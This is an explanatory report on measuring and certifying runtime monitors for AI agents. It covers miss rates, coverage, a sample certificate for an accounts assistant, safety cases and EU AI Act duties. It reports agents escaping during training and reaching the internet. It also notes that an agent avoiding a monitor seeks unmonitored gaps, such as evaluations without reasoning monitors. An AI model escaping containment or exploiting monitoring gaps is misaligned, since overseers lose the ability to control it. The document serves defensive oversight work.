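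Reports of real incidents usually provide far fewer than 300 tests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the original breach. In a separate case in September, the monitoring flagged a model that had reached the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

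The September case is better evidence than a replay of an attack that OpenAI had already learned from. But by the formula above, one success in one trial is compatible with any miss rate up to 95%. The trial also wasn't random, because an escape that no monitor caught might never have become public.

### Measuring coverage

A miss rate describes only the actions that a monitor receives. Coverage is the share of all relevant effects that reach it:

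$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{effects in both the monitor's record and the receipt}}{\text{effects in the receipt}}.$$

If the bank's ledger lists 400 payments this month and 397 have matching records at the gate, coverage is 99.25%. The company should also calculate coverage by value, since the other three payments might include its largest. It should then trace all three. A direct debit may be a known exclusion, but an unexplained payment means the list of paths is incomplete.

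Some effects have no complete receipt, including connections made by scripts. The company can then estimate the total from two imperfect records. Suppose the network exit logs 180 connections, the operating system logs 150, and 135 appear in both. The operating system caught 135 of the exit's 180, or 75%. If it caught the same share of all connections, the total is about

$$\frac{180 \times 150}{135} = 200.$$

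Together, the two logs contain 195 different connections, so about five are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the sensors miss connections independently. If both tend to miss very short connections, the true number is higher.

Reviewing a random sample of the actions a monitor passes can reveal violations it missed. OpenAI's first layer of monitoring uses classifiers that need little compute to check a model's internal activity, and a random 5% of whatever passes goes on for further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If reviewers found 2 violations among 500 sampled actions, the company would estimate 40 among all 10,000 that passed. That estimate is too low if the reviewers also miss violations, and it excludes any that never reached the first layer.

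Even 99.9% coverage can leave most of the risk outside. Let $u$ be the uncovered share of actions, and suppose that an uncovered action is $r$ times as likely to be harmful as a covered one. The uncovered share of harmful actions is

$$\frac{ur}{ur + 1 - u}.$$

With $u = 0.001$:

| How much riskier uncovered actions are | Share of harmful actions outside the monitoring |
|---|---|
| Equally risky | 0.1% |
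| 100 times | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 91% |

High ratios are plausible because the gaps are rarely random. Engineers often leave out new systems, unusual experiments and work done with the normal safeguards switched off. An agent trying to avoid a monitor will also look for the gaps. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in evaluations that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover. By November 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored frontier models in most settings, including "all internal deployments that use tools". If the company's inventory of deployments is complete, that is a much stronger claim than saying it monitors a high percentage of traffic.

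### What a certificate has to state

A certificate should state the rule, the effects it covers, the observation points, the assumptions, the error limits, the test population, the exclusions, the date, and the changes that void it. Readers can't check a 1% miss rate or apply it to new cases without knowing the test population. They may also assume that a cap on payments protects the company from false invoices unless the certificate lists what it excludes.

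David and colleagues divide guarantees into provable, mitigated and out of scope. In their system, a contract's limits on targets and methods are provable if every effect passes through the monitor, which the coverage tests have to check. Checks on the meaning of a request's contents are mitigation. An attacker can bypass them, and they carry no formal guarantee. The accounts company's monitor on reasoning is also mitigation, so the certificate shouldn't rely on it for any limit.

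Ray's reporting standard, published in July 2026, covers the technical part of a certificate. It asks anyone who reports on a runtime guardrail to state:

- the language of the rules, the yes-or-no facts supplied to the gate, and the data that the gate trusts;
- the target miss rate and false-block rate;
- whether the agent can tell that the gate has blocked it, with paired runs that can reveal changes in its behaviour;
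- the calibration population, the reason to expect future cases to resemble it, and the allowance for attacks.

The second item rules out reporting only an overall accuracy score. Ray's example of a usable target is a miss rate of at most 5% with at most 10% of permitted actions blocked.

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

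The two proposals have little overlap:

| | Ray's standard | OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A guardrail on a working agent | A training run, not deployment |
| Errors | Target rates for misses and false blocks | Live monitoring with high recall, meaning few misses |
| Records | The data behind the calibration | Transcripts in storage that nobody can rewrite |
| Decision | None specified | Several senior leaders, each with a veto |
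| Unanswered alarm | None specified | The affected run pauses automatically |

The last two entries for OpenAI come from IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, which adds that the leaders' performance reviews should reflect their responsibility for the safety case. The accounts company needs both approaches, because a miss rate doesn't determine who answers an alarm on a Saturday night, and a manager with a veto can't judge a claim of high recall without a number and a test population.

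In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on a list of known risks, and would count attempted misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. The accounts company can easily count such attempts because its gate logs every refusal.

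Raj reports that by November, OpenAI required every research workload that uses agents to be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room can check for this approval before a job runs, but the approval does not show that the argument in the safety case is sound.

### A certificate for the accounts assistant

We assume that only the gate holds credentials that can move money and that the gate opens every attachment. We also assume that the mail server can't check whether access is still valid when it sends an email, so the company can't prove rule C for queued emails. All the test results below are invented.

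**Accounts assistant, version 3.2. Issued 1 December 2026. Expires 1 June 2027.**

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Payments to any one recipient stay within $5,000 a day | No email with personal data goes to an address off the approved list | The assistant sends nothing after the user withdraws access |
| Strength | Proof under assumptions | Statistical limit | Evidence about past withdrawals |
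| Guarantee | The assistant's payments never exceed the cap | At most 1% of forbidden emails get through, with 95% confidence | A daily report lists anything that left after a withdrawal |
| Effects covered | All payments by the assistant | Emails through the mail tool | Emails, payments and script connections |
| Observation points | Tool call; ledger as a check | Tool call, including attachments | Tool call, network exit, mail server and ledger |
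| Assumptions | Nothing else can pay; the bank pays once, as approved; one identity per recipient; trusted clock; check and update in one step | Future forbidden emails resemble those tested; a block ends the run | The logs are complete and their clocks agree |
| Error limits | None if the assumptions hold | 1% misses; false blocks were 9 of 300 in tests | No limit for future withdrawals; longest delay in tests was 4 seconds |
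| Test population | Every listed path and boundary case | 300 forbidden and 300 permitted emails, each from a separate sandbox run | 60 withdrawals at random moments |
| Exclusions | Direct debits, payments by staff, false invoices within the cap | Text written to fool the judge; data sent by other routes | Messages that left before the withdrawal |

The certificate becomes void after any change of model, prompt, judge, tool, mail provider, permission or network rule. It also becomes void if a monitor misses a planted violation or if the ledger contains a payment by the assistant without a matching approval.

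The gate also allows each run at most two emails to addresses off the list. Even if both were forbidden, the chance of a leak in a run would be at most 2%, provided the 1% limit holds.

Rule A has the strongest guarantee, but that guarantee depends on five assumptions that could be false. If each had a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 5%. The company should therefore put more effort into checking for stray bank credentials than into rechecking the arithmetic.

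For rule C, the 60 tests support more than the certificate claims. If future withdrawals resemble the tests, the company can be 95% confident, by the same formula, that fewer than 5% would have a delay of more than four seconds. It might still prefer to promise only the report, because a busy mail server could behave differently.

People often forget to withdraw a certificate when something changes. The company can make the gate compare the current versions of the model, prompt and tools with those on the certificate, and refuse to release payments or emails if any differ.

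### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, which include those used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some AI in regulated products. An assistant that only pays suppliers is probably outside this category, though one that also evaluated employees could fall within it. Three articles bear on monitoring:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation.
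- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.
- Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

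The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

A company could comply with all three articles and still break rule A, because the articles require the ability to record and intervene but set no maximum miss rate and no time limit for stopping a payment. For example, its software could record a $5,500 day for the printer in full while a trained employee with a stop button was reading something else. Six months of logs might also be too short for an audit, since a company that kept them no longer could have deleted the record of a 2 March payment before an auditor asked about it in late September.

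It is less clear whether a company must show evidence of human oversight for each action. Article 14 mainly concerns the system's design and requires measures in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context. The Act explicitly requires people to check individual results in remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This specific rule suggests that other high-risk systems don't need a signature for every action.

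The argument for evidence about each action depends on the word "effectively". A stop button and a training certificate show that someone could have intervened, but they don't show that anyone was watching when a particular payment went out. An affected person or a regulator will usually ask about that payment rather than the design.

The design-based reading seems closer to the text. Requiring a person to approve everything could also make oversight worse, if reviewers approved requests as readily as Claude Code's users did. A log of approvals would then be poor evidence that anyone had exercised judgement. For irreversible actions, however, the company can easily also record whether a person or the gate made the decision, what information the person had, and how long they took.
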